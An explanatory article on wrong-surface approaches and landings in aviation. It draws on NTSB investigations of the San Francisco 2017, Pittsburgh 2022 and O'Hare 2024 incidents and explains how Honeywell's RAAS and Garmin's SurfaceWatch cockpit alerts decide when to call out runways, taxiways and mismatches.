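# Cockpit and Air Traffic Control Alerts Against Wrong-Surface Approaches

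## What a wrong-surface approach is and what an alert has to know

In a wrong-surface approach, an aircraft coming in to land lines up with a taxiway, or with a runway or airport other than the one air traffic control cleared it to use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the term "wrong-surface events" for these approaches, the landings that sometimes follow, and take-offs from the wrong place. *Wrong-Surface Events*, an article in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, gives the FAA's full definition. Usually a pilot or controller notices the mistake before it causes harm. Equipment makers and the FAA have added automatic checks that compare the aircraft's measured position and path with a stored map and alert the pilots or the tower controller when the two do not match.

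### Runways, approaches and clearances

A runway takes its number from its compass heading in tens of degrees, so an aircraft landing on runway 28 is flying roughly west, at about 280 degrees. Large airports often have two or three parallel runways, which share a number and are told apart by a letter. 28L and 28R are the left and right runways of a pair as the arriving pilot sees them, and 10C is the centre one of three. Taxiways, which aircraft use to move between runway and terminal, often run parallel to the runways too. Paint and lighting are supposed to keep pilots from confusing these surfaces. Axios' *Airports get new tech to prevent off-runway landings* lists the large numbers, aiming points and "piano key" threshold stripes that mark a runway, and notes that runways and taxiways have different lights at night.

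On an instrument approach, pilots follow guidance from radio or satellite equipment to the runway. The instrument landing system (ILS), common at large airports, includes a transmitter called a localizer, whose beam marks the extended centreline, an imaginary line continuing the middle of the runway out along the approach path. Parallel runways have localizers on different frequencies, each with its own identifier, so a crew that has tuned the right frequency and received the right identifier has good evidence of which runway lies ahead. On a visual approach, pilots find the runway and steer to it by looking out of the window.

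A crew on a visual approach can tune the ILS as a backup. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of US government and industry, wants this to become routine. In *Air Traffic Control Policies and Procedures* (2022), CAST asked the FAA to develop a way to ensure that arriving crews use whatever alignment equipment is working.

At an airport with a control tower, controllers give permission to land by voice. According to the FAA Safety Team's notice to pilots, *Wrong Surface Landing Incidents* (2017), the controller assigns a runway, the pilot identifies it by sight, the controller issues a landing clearance and the pilot lands. The pilot also repeats the clearance, and the controller listens for mistakes. This readback catches misheard words but doesn't check that the pilot is looking at the runway they both named. Pilots who land on the wrong runway have "frequently" read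 back the right one, according to the notice. Controllers cannot always see the mistake from the tower, particularly where runways are close together.

### Reading back one runway and flying to another

The usual explanation is expectation bias. A pilot who expects a runway in a certain place sees a long strip there, accepts it as the runway, and then gives too little weight to anything that contradicts this first impression. A later FAA notice describes pilots who correctly read back their assigned runway but fly to the one they normally use or expected. Training can only partly address the problem. SKYbrary's *Flight Crew Expectation Bias* cites the view of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, that the bias arises automatically and is hard to overcome once established.

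A landing at Chicago O'Hare on 25 September 2024 followed this course almost exactly, though the investigators emphasized a related bias. *Wrong surface or wrong airport* (2026) reprints the NTSB's findings. Envoy flight 3936, an Embraer 170 with 68 people aboard, was cleared for the ILS approach to runway 10C, and the crew read the clearance back correctly. The captain had programmed 10C into the flight management computer, which stores the planned route and approach, but the crew could not pick up the ILS identifier. The flight data recorder showed that one of the navigation radios was tuned to the correct localizer frequency, 108.95 MHz, for four seconds before it changed to 108.4. The captain reloaded the approach and tried tuning by hand, then gave up, and the crew continued visually. The captain told the tower that they were on the visual approach to 10C, and the controller cleared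 them to land on 10C, but they landed on 10L.

Every radio call that named a runway named the correct one. The NTSB attributed the error to the crew being overloaded by the radio problem and to what it called planned continuation bias, the tendency to continue with a plan as conditions change. The tower controller noticed the misalignment but, instead of telling the crew, arranged with the controller responsible for 10L to let them land there. The NTSB judged this contrary to FAA directives.

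### San Francisco, 2017

The NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759, Airbus A320-211, C-FKCK, San Francisco, California* (2018) describes the case that drew most attention to the problem. Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, the controller at San Francisco cleared Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320 with 140 people aboard, to land on runway 28R. The parallel runway, 28L, was closed. Both pilots had received notice of the closure, but neither remembered it on the approach. Expecting to see two runways, the captain mistook 28R for 28L and lined up with the next strip to the right, taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to depart. The ILS would have shown the crew that they were not lined up with 28R, but the first officer had not tuned it by hand, a step that no other approach in the airline's A320 database required, and the captain had not noticed. The pilots saw lights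 on what they believed was their runway and asked the tower whether it was clear. The controller confirmed, correctly, that 28R was clear. The A320 descended to 100 feet above the ground and passed over the first airliner. The crew then began a go-around, breaking off the landing to climb away, but the aircraft sank to about 60 feet and passed over the second airliner before it started to climb. The tower had a surveillance system that tracks traffic on and near the airport surface, but it was not designed to predict a collision involving an arrival lined up with a taxiway, and it raised no alarm.

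Axios lists earlier airliner landings on taxiways at Newark in 2006, Atlanta in 2009 and Seattle in 2015. In 2011 the NTSB asked the FAA to have tower surveillance systems detect taxiway landings, and it closed the request that September as "Unacceptable Action". The FAA moved faster after San Francisco. It demonstrated such a function in February 2018, and ASDE-X Taxiway Arrival Prediction (ATAP), which warns controllers when an arriving aircraft is heading for a taxiway, went into service at Seattle the same year. According to the FAA's *National Runway Safety Plan 2024-2026*, ATAP is at 43 airports.

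### The 2021 misalignment study

The San Francisco incident also led the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to set up a team of airline pilots, controllers, safety analysts and manufacturers to study misaligned approaches in general. Its results appeared in the *Approach and Landing Misalignment Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2021). The team analyzed mandatory and voluntary reports filed between July 2015 and October 2017, mostly by US airlines and general aviation operators. It then looked at mandatory reports up to February 2019 and found no difference in the causes large enough to justify extending the full analysis.

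Most of the reported events were approaches to the wrong runway, followed by wrong-runway landings and wrong-airport approaches. The wrong-runway approaches tended to be less severe than the other kinds because a parallel runway may well be empty, as 10L was at O'Hare, while a taxiway beside a busy runway tends to hold a queue of aircraft full of fuel and passengers.

The team identified pilot error and pilot human factors as contributing in about 80% of the reports. A report could list several factors, so pilots were not necessarily the only cause in these events. The team also recorded controllers who issued a wrong clearance or missed a wrong readback. The most common pilot errors were mistakes in programming the flight management computer and failures to monitor or cross-check. Expectation bias was the most common human factor, ahead of task saturation and distraction. Often the controller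 had changed the assigned runway or had assigned one that the crew had not briefed, or one pilot had altered the flight management system without telling the other.

Good visibility was another common circumstance. AVweb's *FAA Warns Against Wrong-Surface Landings* reported that over 90% of the events the FAA had reviewed happened in daylight. These errors are probably less common in poor weather because crews then have to fly the instrument approach, which guides them to the right runway.

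### How often it happens

The FAA counted 1,641 wrong-surface approaches and landings from October 2016 to December 2022, about five a week, according to the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee's *GAJSC Incorrect Surfaces Study*. General aviation, which covers private and most other non-airline flying, accounted for 83% of them. Airlines and other operators accounted for the remaining 280 or so, a little under one a week. The study counts wrong-runway, wrong-airport and taxiway landings separately from wrong-surface approaches, and wrong-runway landings are its second most common type of event. It is therefore less reassuring than the committee suggests that none of the wrong-surface approaches it studied ended in a landing on the wrong surface.

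The FAA does not appear to have published a newer total for wrong-surface events alone. Its recent figures are for runway incursions, and AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reported more than 1,600 of those in 2025. The FAA's *Runway Incursion Mitigation Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Summary Report* defines an incursion as the incorrect presence of any aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. That definition includes landings on the wrong runway and many other events, but excludes landings on taxiways.

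Wrong-surface approaches are rare on airline flights. SKYbrary cites a review by the International Air Transport Association that found 164 usable reports of incorrect line-ups, or one for every 156,088 flights. Crews do not report everything, so the true rate is probably higher. At the reported rate, an alert that went off wrongly on one correct approach in 10,000 would produce about 16 false alarms for each real error, and crews would soon learn to discount it.

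### Three questions

An automatic check on an approach can try to answer three different questions, and each needs more information than the one before.

1. **Is the aircraft lined up with any runway?** This is the *any-runway question*. It needs the aircraft's position, height and direction of travel, and a map of where the runways are.
2. **Which runway is it lined up with?** The *which-runway question* takes the same inputs, but the position and the map must be accurate enough to separate neighbouring runways, and the map must carry their names.
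3. **Is that the cleared runway?** The *cleared-runway question* needs all of this and the controller's clearance as well.

At San Francisco, checking whether the A320 was lined up with any runway would have been enough, because there was no runway under its path. That check would not have helped at O'Hare, where the Embraer was perfectly lined up with a runway. Nor would it help in most of the events in the CAST study, or in an approach to the wrong airport, where the aircraft is lined up with a real runway several miles from the intended one.

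Parallel runways make it hard to tell which runway an aircraft is approaching. Heading doesn't help, since both runways have the same one. If their centrelines are 750 feet apart, a pilot five nautical miles out sees the two thresholds only about 1.4 degrees apart. At one mile the angle is 7 degrees, but an airliner at 140 knots is then about 26 seconds from the runway. Satellite positioning can easily resolve 750 feet, but it cannot show which runway the pilot intends to use, and an aircraft turning towards the farther runway may cross the nearer one's centreline on the way. CAST's team similarly noted that the correct and incorrect paths to parallel runways run so close together that the error is hard to detect early. Approach paths to runways on different headings may be miles apart.

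The cleared runway is also hard to determine because controllers normally give landing clearances by voice over the radio, and a cockpit computer has no direct access to them. The closest substitute on board is the runway the crew has programmed into the flight management computer. This would have worked at O'Hare, where the computer was set to 10C. But programming mistakes are among the most common pilot errors in the CAST study. An alert that compared the aircraft's path with the programmed runway would miss a crew that entered the wrong runway and flew to it. It would also go off when a crew correctly followed a late runway change without reprogramming the computer. A tower system has better access to the controller's side of the exchange. Approach Runway Verification (ARV), a newer FAA tool for controllers, checks arrivals against their assigned runways.

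The NTSB's recommendations after San Francisco reflect this difference. The agency asked the FAA to require that aircraft landing at the main airports in busy controlled airspace have a cockpit system that alerts pilots when they are not aligned with a runway. It asked the FAA to work with manufacturers to develop the technology for alerts about the *intended* runway, and to require it once it existed.

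CAST's team sorted cockpit equipment differently, by what the crew receives. Situational awareness technologies give pilots a better sense of where they are on the approach. Advisory technologies announce which runway the aircraft is lined up with, as the Runway Awareness and Advisory System (RAAS) can do by comparing satellite position with a runway database. Alerting technologies also include corrective action when the aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway, one that is too short, or something that is not a runway. The team recommended all three classes but did not review individual products, so its recommendation doesn't show how well any particular product works.

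The distinction between advising and alerting matters most on parallel runways. A spoken advisory names the runway the aircraft is approaching but leaves the crew to compare it with their clearance. At O'Hare, to catch the error from an advisory, two overloaded pilots who were sure they were approaching 10C would have had to hear "ten left" and notice that one word was wrong.

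## How cockpit systems compare the aircraft's position with a runway map

The avionics manufacturer Honeywell introduced RAAS in 2004 as software for its Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS), a computer that warns crews when they are in danger of flying into terrain. EGPWS already used satellite position, height and an airport database, so the runway calls could run on equipment that many aircraft carried. In 2009 Honeywell extended the software and began selling it as SmartRunway and SmartLanding, according to Honeywell Aerospace's *SURF-A Adds Critical Runway Safety Protection*. Pilots and manuals still use the name RAAS for the runway calls.

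Honeywell's *Product Description SmartRunway/SmartLanding Functions of the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System* (2010) gives the exact rules for the system's calls, two of which bear directly on wrong-surface approaches. Crews hear the routine advisory "Approaching", followed by a runway name, on ordinary landings. Most crews will seldom or never hear the alert "Caution Taxiway".

### What triggers the "Approaching" call

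RAAS takes the aircraft's position from GPS, with a resolution of 50 feet or better, and compares it with the stored position and heading of each nearby runway. The crew hears a message such as "Approaching two five right" when the aircraft meets four conditions at once:

- **Height:** it is between 750 and 300 feet above the airport's elevation, a measure usually written AFE, for "above field elevation".
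- **Distance:** it is less than 3 nautical miles from the near end of the runway.
- **Direction:** its track over the ground is within 20 degrees of the runway heading.
- **Sideways offset:** its distance from the extended centreline is no more than the runway's width plus 100 feet for every nautical mile still to go. The limit stops growing at the runway's width plus 200 feet.

On a normal approach, height determines when the call comes. Airliners usually descend at about 3 degrees, losing roughly 320 feet per nautical mile. Three miles out, an aircraft on a path to cross the start of the runway at 50 feet is still at about 1,000 feet. It reaches 750 feet at 2.2 miles and 300 feet at 0.8 miles, and the call has to come between those two points. The 3-mile limit matters only for an aircraft flying unusually low.

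The direction test is loose. An aircraft flying at 140 knots on a track 20 degrees off the runway heading moves sideways at about 80 feet per second and can cross the whole zone around the runway's centreline in about nine seconds. The published rule sets no minimum time in the zone, so an aircraft turning towards the farther of two parallel runways could trigger the call for the nearer one as it crosses that runway's zone.

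### Delayed, repeated and plural calls

Many crews already have a callout at 500 feet, so RAAS does not play its message between 550 and 450 feet, to avoid overlap. If the aircraft first meets the four conditions inside that window, the crew hears the message once the aircraft is below 450 feet. Airbus aircraft have a callout at 400 feet, so their operators can move the window to between 450 and 350 feet.

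Every other EGPWS message also takes priority over this one. On a steep, fast approach, the other callouts can fill the available time, and the software drops the RAAS message if it hasn't played by the time the aircraft reaches 300 feet. Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) says the 300-foot floor is meant to avoid distracting the crew when their workload is high.

RAAS plays the message once for each runway the aircraft lines up with. In Honeywell's example, a crew flies an instrument approach to one runway, then side-steps, moving across to land on the parallel one. The crew would normally hear a call for the original runway and then one for the new runway, which confirms that they have lined up with the one they intended. But a crew that side-steps or drifts across below 300 feet gets no second call, so the last runway name they heard is that of the original runway.

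When two runways meet the conditions at the same time, the crew hears "Approaching runways", followed by a specific runway's name once the software can identify it. The sideways limit for a runway 150 feet wide is at most 350 feet, so two parallel runways of that width can both qualify only if their centrelines are less than 700 feet apart. The pair in the earlier example is 750 feet apart, so the aircraft is always too far from at least one of them. Runways that are not quite parallel can also trigger the plural call if their approach paths come close enough together.

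### Working the sideways limit

For a runway 150 feet wide, the limit one mile out is 150 + 100 = 250 feet. At two miles it is 150 + 200 = 350 feet, and it stays at 350 feet farther out. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021) and Honeywell's pilot's guide both simplify the rule to about 200 feet plus the runway's width, which is correct at two miles or more but overstates the limit closer in.

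The taper matters when a crew lines up with a taxiway or another runway beside the runway. In the table below, an aircraft flies along the centreline of a taxiway or second runway parallel to a 150-foot-wide runway. The last three columns show whether the aircraft is close enough to the 150-foot-wide runway for the system to give that runway's name. The heights assume the 3-degree path described above.

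| Distance to go | Height AFE | Sideways limit | Taxiway 300 ft away | Taxiway 400 ft away | Parallel runway 1,200 ft away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 miles | 750 ft | 350 ft | Yes | No | No |
| 2.0 miles | 690 ft | 350 ft | Yes | No | No |
| 1.5 miles | 530 ft | 300 ft | On the limit | No | No |
| 1.0 mile | 370 ft | 250 ft | No | No | No |
| 0.8 miles | 300 ft | 230 ft | No | No | No |

The system can distinguish between the parallel runways. An aircraft approaching the second runway is 1,200 feet to the side of the original one, which is far outside the limit for the original runway, and it meets all the conditions for the second. The system therefore correctly announces the name of the runway the aircraft is approaching, which gives the crew a chance to notice if it is the wrong one.

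On the approach to the taxiway 400 feet away, the crew hears no runway name, but at two miles the aircraft is only 50 feet outside the limit, a margin equal to the coarsest GPS resolution Honeywell accepts. Seen from the runway, 50 feet at that distance is about a quarter of a degree, and a crew flying by eye can easily be that far off the taxiway's centreline. If the runway is 200 feet wide, every limit grows by 50 feet and the margin disappears.

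RAAS can mislead a crew lined up with a taxiway 300 feet from the runway. The aircraft is within the limit when it descends through 750 feet and stays within it until 1.5 miles from the runway, so RAAS would announce the neighbouring runway. A crew cleared to land on 28R would hear "Approaching two eight right", as they expected. They would get no alert when the aircraft later moved outside the limit. If they had joined the taxiway's centreline only in the last 1.5 miles, they would have heard nothing.

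Honeywell cautions that an aircraft may be heading for a runway even if RAAS makes no "Approaching" call. For example, another message may have taken priority, or RAAS may not cover the airport.

### What a correct runway name leaves out

RAAS has no information about the controller's clearance or the crew's intentions, so it identifies the runway but leaves the pilots to check that it is the one they were cleared to use. It also has no access to notices of temporary closures, so it announces a closed runway the same way as an open one.

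The message doesn't include the airport's name either. If two neighbouring airports each have a runway 16, a crew approaching the wrong airport still hears the callout it expects, "Approaching one six".

An optional check on runway length can catch some of these errors indirectly. The airline sets a nominal landing length for each aircraft type. If the runway ahead is shorter than that, RAAS adds the runway's length to the usual call, as in "Approaching two five left, three thousand eight hundred available". The airline can also enable a caution, "Caution short runway, short runway", which sounds if the crew continue the approach below the window reserved for the 500-foot callout. Like the "Approaching" call, the caution does not sound below 300 feet.

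A large jet heading for a small airport near its destination could trigger both messages, even though the software has no information about where the jet is supposed to land. The length check cannot distinguish between two long parallel runways. It also does not account for the aircraft's weight, the wind or the condition of the runway surface, so the absence of an alert does not mean that the runway is long enough. Airlines can instead have RAAS announce the length on every approach, which gives an attentive crew a second fact to compare with their plan.

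### "Caution Taxiway" without a map of taxiways

The taxiway alert is a separate test, made lower down. Honeywell specifies that "Caution Taxiway, Caution Taxiway" sounds when all of the following are true:

- The aircraft is in the air, between 150 and 250 feet above the ground.
- It is climbing at less than 450 feet per minute, or descending.
- It is within 5 nautical miles of a runway.
- It is not lined up with a runway.

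The climb-rate condition prevents the alert from sounding when a crew has already begun a go-around and is climbing. The message plays once. According to Honeywell's pilot's guide, the alert can sound again once the aircraft is more than 400 feet above the ground, so it can warn the crew if they make the same mistake on a second approach.

The taxiway alert uses height above ground level (AGL), which the radio altimeter measures from the ground directly below the aircraft. The "Approaching" call uses height above the airport, which on the 737 MAX is the aircraft's pressure altitude minus a runway elevation from the database, according to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*. The two heights are almost the same over flat land or water near the airport, but they differ if the runway stands on higher ground. An aircraft 250 feet above land that lies 100 feet lower than the runway is only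 150 feet above the runway, so the taxiway alert comes later in the approach than it would if the land were level with the runway.

RAAS stores the locations of runways but not taxiways. When an aircraft is low and near a runway but not lined up with any runway, the system treats it as about to land on a taxiway. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal, when RAAS was still a prototype, that Honeywell had left taxiways out because the information was not available.

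Checking whether the aircraft is lined up with a runway requires only a runway database, which is much smaller than a complete airport map. The same rule covers a taxiway, an aircraft parking area or a road. At San Francisco, the A320 was not lined up with any runway as it descended from 250 to 150 feet, so its path met the conditions for an alert that did not depend on a map of taxiway C.

The disadvantage is that the software cannot distinguish a taxiway from a legitimate landing surface missing from its database, such as a newly built runway, so the word "taxiway" in the message may be wrong. In 2011 the EGPWS database covered runways at least 3,500 feet long, so under the published rule a landing on a shorter strip could also trigger the alert if a listed runway was within 5 miles. Airports occasionally authorize landings on a taxiway while their only runway is closed for repairs, and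 Honeywell advises crews making these landings to include the expected alert in their briefing beforehand.

The alert's behaviour is less clear when a taxiway is very close to a runway, because the rule does not define "lined up" with an angle or a distance. If the sideways limit from the "Approaching" call applies, it has shrunk to about 210 feet when an aircraft on a 3-degree path is 250 feet up. An aircraft over the centreline of a taxiway 300 feet away would be well outside that limit, and the alert would sound. The crew would then have heard the name of their cleared runway at 750 feet and "Caution Taxiway" at 250 feet. They should believe the caution, because RAAS made that check closer to the runway and with a narrower limit, but a crew who took the first message as confirmation may need a moment to accept it.

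### Whether newer versions work differently

Honeywell's detailed rules date from 2010, but later documents match them. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (October 2021 edition) gives the same heights, distance, angle and silent window for the "Approaching" call. SKYbrary's *Runway Awareness and Advisory System (RAAS)* (2025) still refers readers to the 2010 product description for details. Honeywell Aerospace's *SmartRunway and SmartLanding* still lists the functions as optional software for EGPWS.

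Aircraft differ more in which functions they have. The original RAAS gave only spoken advisories. A later software version added the taxiway-landing alert and text on the terrain display, which can show "APP 34L" in green for a routine approach and "TAXIWAY" in amber for the alert. Boeing's (2017) list of RAAS functions for its own aircraft includes a caution for taking off from a taxiway but not for landing on one. The 737 MAX manual likewise lists no taxiway alert among its approach callouts. An airliner can therefore have RAAS but not warn its crew about a taxiway landing.

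Honeywell's newest addition, SURF-A, warns crews when another aircraft is on or entering the runway they are using. It uses the positions that aircraft broadcast by radio, together with GPS and detailed airport maps. Honeywell expected certification on the Boeing 757, 737 NG and 737 MAX by the end of 2026. SURF-A could help a crew who had lined up with an occupied runway, whether or not it was the right one, but it has no conflict to detect if the wrong runway is empty.

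### Garmin's taxiway alert

Garmin, which makes integrated cockpit displays, has a competing product called SurfaceWatch. *Garmin systems improve runway safety*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), lists it as available on Garmin's G2000, G3000 and G5000 cockpits.

Garmin's *Taxiway Landing* (2026) describes a rule much like Honeywell's. The aircraft must be less than 250 feet above the ground, within one nautical mile of the start of a runway, and not aligned with a runway. The system must also have determined that the aircraft is on final approach. Garmin's *Landing Alerts* (2026) says this generally happens within a couple of miles of the runway.

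| | Honeywell taxiway caution | Garmin taxiway alert |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 150 to 250 ft | Below 250 ft |
| Distance from a runway | Within 5 miles | Within 1 mile of the threshold |
| Other flight condition | Not climbing at 450 ft per minute or more | System has identified a final approach |
| Runway condition | Not lined up with a runway | Not aligned with a runway |
| Spoken message | "Caution Taxiway" | "Not a Runway" |

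On a standard 3-degree approach, Honeywell's and Garmin's alerts would sound at nearly the same moment, because the aircraft reaches 250 feet about 0.6 miles from the runway, inside both distance limits. An aircraft that is low but farther out, such as one landing on a private strip three miles from a large airport, could set off Honeywell's alert but should not set off Garmin's. An aircraft that swerves towards a taxiway in the last 150 feet of its descent is below Honeywell's altitude band, but Garmin's published rule has no lower limit.

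Garmin's spoken message is also the more accurate of the two. Garmin's *Alerts* (2026) gives the wording as "Not a Runway", and neither system has established more than that. Garmin's display also shows "Approaching TWY", which goes beyond what the system has established.

### Checking the runway against the flight plan

SurfaceWatch also compares the runway the aircraft is aligned with to the arrival runway in its flight plan, a check absent from Honeywell's RAAS rules. Garmin's *Check Runway* (2026) describes the alert given when the two differ. Like the taxiway alert, it requires an identified final approach, a height below 250 feet and a distance of less than one mile from the threshold. The crew hears "Check Runway", and the display shows the runway the aircraft is lined up with and the distance to it.

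Boeing's 2017 list of RAAS functions contains no such comparison for landing. It is unclear whether Airbus or Collins Aerospace, another large avionics maker, offers one.

With RAAS, the crew compare runway names themselves. Garmin's system compares the two runways for them, and they hear a message only when the runways don't match.

But the flight plan may not match the clearance. The table uses the O'Hare runways to show four possible approaches and the message each would produce if the aircraft had either system.

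| Cleared runway | Runway in flight plan | Aircraft lined up with | RAAS advisory | Garmin's check | Result of Garmin's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10C | 10C | 10L | "Approaching one zero left" | "Check Runway" | Error caught |
| 10C | 10L | 10L | "Approaching one zero left" | Silent | Error missed |
| 10L, after a late change | 10C | 10C | "Approaching one zero center" | Silent | Error missed |
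| 10L, after a late change | 10C | 10L | "Approaching one zero left" | "Check Runway" | Nuisance alert |

The first row matches Envoy flight 3936. In the third row, the controller has changed the runway, but the crew have continued to the original one.

A wrong entry, as in the second row, can affect the navigation displays as well as the alert. If the crew use the same entry to set up the displays, the displays will guide them accurately to the wrong runway. Garmin's system then gives no alert, because the displays and the flight plan agree. The RAAS advisory still names the runway ahead, so a pilot who remembers the clearance can notice that it is the wrong one.

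Garmin's system cannot distinguish the correct approach in the fourth row from the error in the first, because both rows have the same planned runway and the same actual runway. The company acknowledges the problem. It classes "Check Runway" as an amber caution rather than a red warning because controllers fairly often redirect aircraft to a parallel runway.

The low trigger height probably also helps, because most crews have finished any side-step by 250 feet and the system is less likely to interrupt one. But RAAS can announce the runway from 750 feet, which gives a crew who notice the wrong name much more time to respond.

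Garmin's comparison should also detect an approach to the wrong airport, since the runway ahead is not the one in the flight plan. This depends on the system recognizing a final approach at an airport other than the programmed destination, and it is unclear from Garmin's description whether it does. The system also cannot make the comparison if the crew fly a visual approach without selecting an arrival runway.

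## Why an installed cockpit alert can stay silent

United Airlines flight 2627 landed on the wrong runway at Pittsburgh on 21 June 2022. The aircraft had a Runway Awareness and Advisory System (RAAS), but the crew did not hear the runway's name during the approach because United had turned that callout off. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2023) covers the crew's mistake and the airline's choice of settings.

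### United flight 2627

The Boeing 737-9 was flying from Chicago O'Hare with 174 people aboard, in daylight and good visibility. The airline's flight plan showed an arrival on runway 28L. After reading the airport's information broadcast, the crew planned for 28C instead, and the first officer programmed that approach into the flight management computer. When the crew were about 25 miles from the airport, the approach controller told them to expect a visual approach to runway 32, so the first officer loaded it. The controller then offered 28C, the crew accepted, and the first officer programmed 28C again.

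Runways 28C and 28L are parallel, with centrelines about 1,200 feet apart. Each has a precision approach path indicator (PAPI), a row of lights on the runway's left side that shows pilots whether they are too high or too low. The captain saw one PAPI from about 6.5 miles away and took it for 28C's. Runway 28L was easier to see. SKYbrary's *B39M, Pittsburgh USA, 2022* notes that it was wider and had approach lights, including a flashing sequence leading towards the runway, while 28C had no approach lights.

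The captain asked the first officer to extend the approach centreline on the display, which would have let them check their alignment, but the first officer found both of the flight computer's control displays blank. The computers had reset because of a known software fault, and Boeing had issued a service bulletin about the corrected software the month before.

The crew remembered the displays coming back between 700 and 1,000 feet above the ground, roughly a minute before landing. However, the flight data recorder showed that the computers were sending valid data again after 23 seconds, about four minutes before landing. The NTSB concluded that the reset did not cause the crew to line up with the wrong runway, because they were flying by eye in good weather, but it listed the distraction as a contributing factor. SKYbrary's account gives the fault less weight because it cleared so early.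 But the first officer may have kept trying to restore the guidance, since the crew said none appeared when the displays returned.

Radar data showed the aircraft joining the approach to 28L about six miles out, after the tower had cleared it to land on 28C. At about two miles, the first officer asked the controller to confirm the clearance to 28C, and the controller did. The answer was correct, but it could only reassure a crew who believed they were lined up with 28C. The controller at San Francisco had given the Air Canada crew the same kind of reassurance when he told them that 28R was clear.

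The Pittsburgh controller noticed the mistake after confirming the clearance. No aircraft or vehicles were on or near 28L, and he decided landing there was better than a go-around from low altitude. The NTSB treated this as a permitted use of judgement, because the FAA's air traffic control order lets controllers use their best judgement in situations it does not cover.

That reasoning is hard to reconcile with another part of the order, which the NTSB also quotes. A controller who becomes aware that an aircraft is aligned with the wrong surface should verify the alignment if there is time, then "inform the pilot" and issue instructions or a new clearance. The NTSB describes no such warning at Pittsburgh. Landing on 28L may well have been the safest outcome, but the controller could have told the crew they were lined up with it and cleared them to land there. The NTSB later took a stricter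 view of the O'Hare controller who also let a misaligned aircraft land without telling its crew.

### Which RAAS call could have helped

United had disabled the "Approaching" call to reduce distractions on final approach and maintain what it called a "quiet cockpit", but its 737 manual listed "Caution Taxiway" among the alerts for approach and landing. That caution could not have helped at Pittsburgh even if it was enabled and working, because flight 2627 was lined up with a runway rather than a taxiway.

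The aircraft was lined up with the wrong runway, 28L, and RAAS would have called "Approaching two eight left". The centreline of 28L is much too far from 28C for RAAS to confuse the two. On a standard 3-degree descent, the call becomes possible about 2.2 miles from the runway. The first officer questioned the clearance at about two miles, so the crew would have heard the call within seconds of that question, with nearly a minute left before landing.

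The NTSB wrote that this "might have precluded the wrong runway landing", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. The agency also wrote that RAAS would have alerted the crew that their runway did not match their clearance. That overstates what the call does, because the pilots would still have had to notice that "left" was wrong. The controller confirmed 28C at almost the same moment, which could have made that harder.

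RAAS has one advantage over a system such as Garmin's, which compares the runway ahead with the one programmed in the flight plan. RAAS takes position directly from GPS and runway locations from its own database, so the reset of the flight computers may not have affected it. A flight-plan check would have worked only if the programmed runway was still stored after the reset.

The NTSB made no safety recommendations after the incident, to United or to other airlines.

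### Other causes of silence

An airline turns each RAAS function on or off separately in a configuration file. Honeywell makes the "Approaching" call a global option, so the airline's choice applies to every aircraft using the file. One file can cover up to 20 aircraft types, so a single setting can remove the call from an airline's whole fleet.

Turning the call on doesn't guarantee that a crew will hear it. Honeywell's own description of the system includes several other limitations.

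| Circumstance | Effect on the "Approaching" call |
|---|---|
| The airline has turned the call off | It never sounds |
| Honeywell has not validated the airport's runway data | It does not sound at that airport |
| Satellite position is not accurate enough | RAAS becomes unavailable |
| Other EGPWS messages take priority | It sounds late, or not at all if the aircraft reaches 300 feet first |
| The crew are talking or using the radio | It can sound at the same time, and they may miss it |
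| The database has a runway in the wrong place | It can sound late or when it should not |
| The runway is closed, or is not the cleared one | It sounds normally, with no sign of a problem |

In 2010 Honeywell was still validating airports, starting with the major commercial ones, and offered to prioritize the routes its customers flew. Most airline destinations may have been added since, but the database can still be out of date, particularly after an airport builds a new runway or changes the length of an old one.

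The accuracy of satellite positioning can vary during a flight. Signals may reflect off nearby objects or slow down in the atmosphere, and the satellites in view may be badly placed for an accurate fix. RAAS monitors this accuracy and stops working when accuracy falls too low. Without this check, a position error of a few hundred feet could make it name the wrong parallel runway. Interference with satellite signals can also make RAAS unavailable, and may affect other equipment too.

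Competing sounds are a problem partly because the alert is relatively quiet. By default, RAAS plays the "Approaching" call 6 decibels below the level of an EGPWS warning, about as loud as a routine height callout. A radio exchange like the one at Pittsburgh could easily drown it out. RAAS can also show the runway name as text, but only if the pilots have selected the terrain display.

### Losing the system without being told

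Crews get no message in flight when the basic advisory function stops working. Honeywell reasons that the cockpit needs no "not available" light because RAAS only gives advice and an aircraft may depart without it. A self-test reveals the fault, and the terrain display can also show the status of RAAS, but both checks are available only on the ground.

Airlines that have enabled any of the RAAS cautions, such as the one for taxiway landings, are an exception. On their aircraft, the system can turn on the "GPWS INOP" light, which indicates to the crew that part of the ground proximity warning system is inoperative. Airlines that use only the advisories don't get this warning.

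Silence is therefore difficult to interpret. Crews who normally hear a runway name on every approach may notice when it doesn't come and can check their position, but crews whose airline has disabled the call don't get that cue. Most pilots will never hear the taxiway caution in service, so they also can't tell from its absence on an ordinary approach whether it would work.

### The case for a quiet cockpit

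United had a reasonable basis for disabling the call, since pilots on final approach are already listening to height callouts, radio messages and each other. The *Runway Safety Alerting Subgroup Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2024), from an FAA advisory committee, says airline and pilot experience shows that redundant information and nuisance alerts can cause problems at critical times. The committee wanted operators to be able to configure alerts for their own aircraft and routes.

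The rarity of the error strengthens this argument. A pilot who made 500 landings a year for 30 years would hear about 15,000 runway names. At the error rate reported by the International Air Transport Association, that pilot would have roughly a one in ten chance of ever hearing the name of a wrong runway. Some pilots probably stop noticing the call.

But the quiet option removes the only Honeywell call that can distinguish between two suitable parallel runways. The short-runway messages help only if the wrong runway is too short for the aircraft. An airline that keeps the taxiway caution and disables the runway name is protected against taxiway landings, which are rarer and often more dangerous, but not against approaches to the wrong runway, the most common error in CAST's study.

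The call also takes only a few seconds on each approach and requires no action when the name is right. Garmin's comparison with the flight plan is a quieter alternative, but only as reliable as the flight plan.

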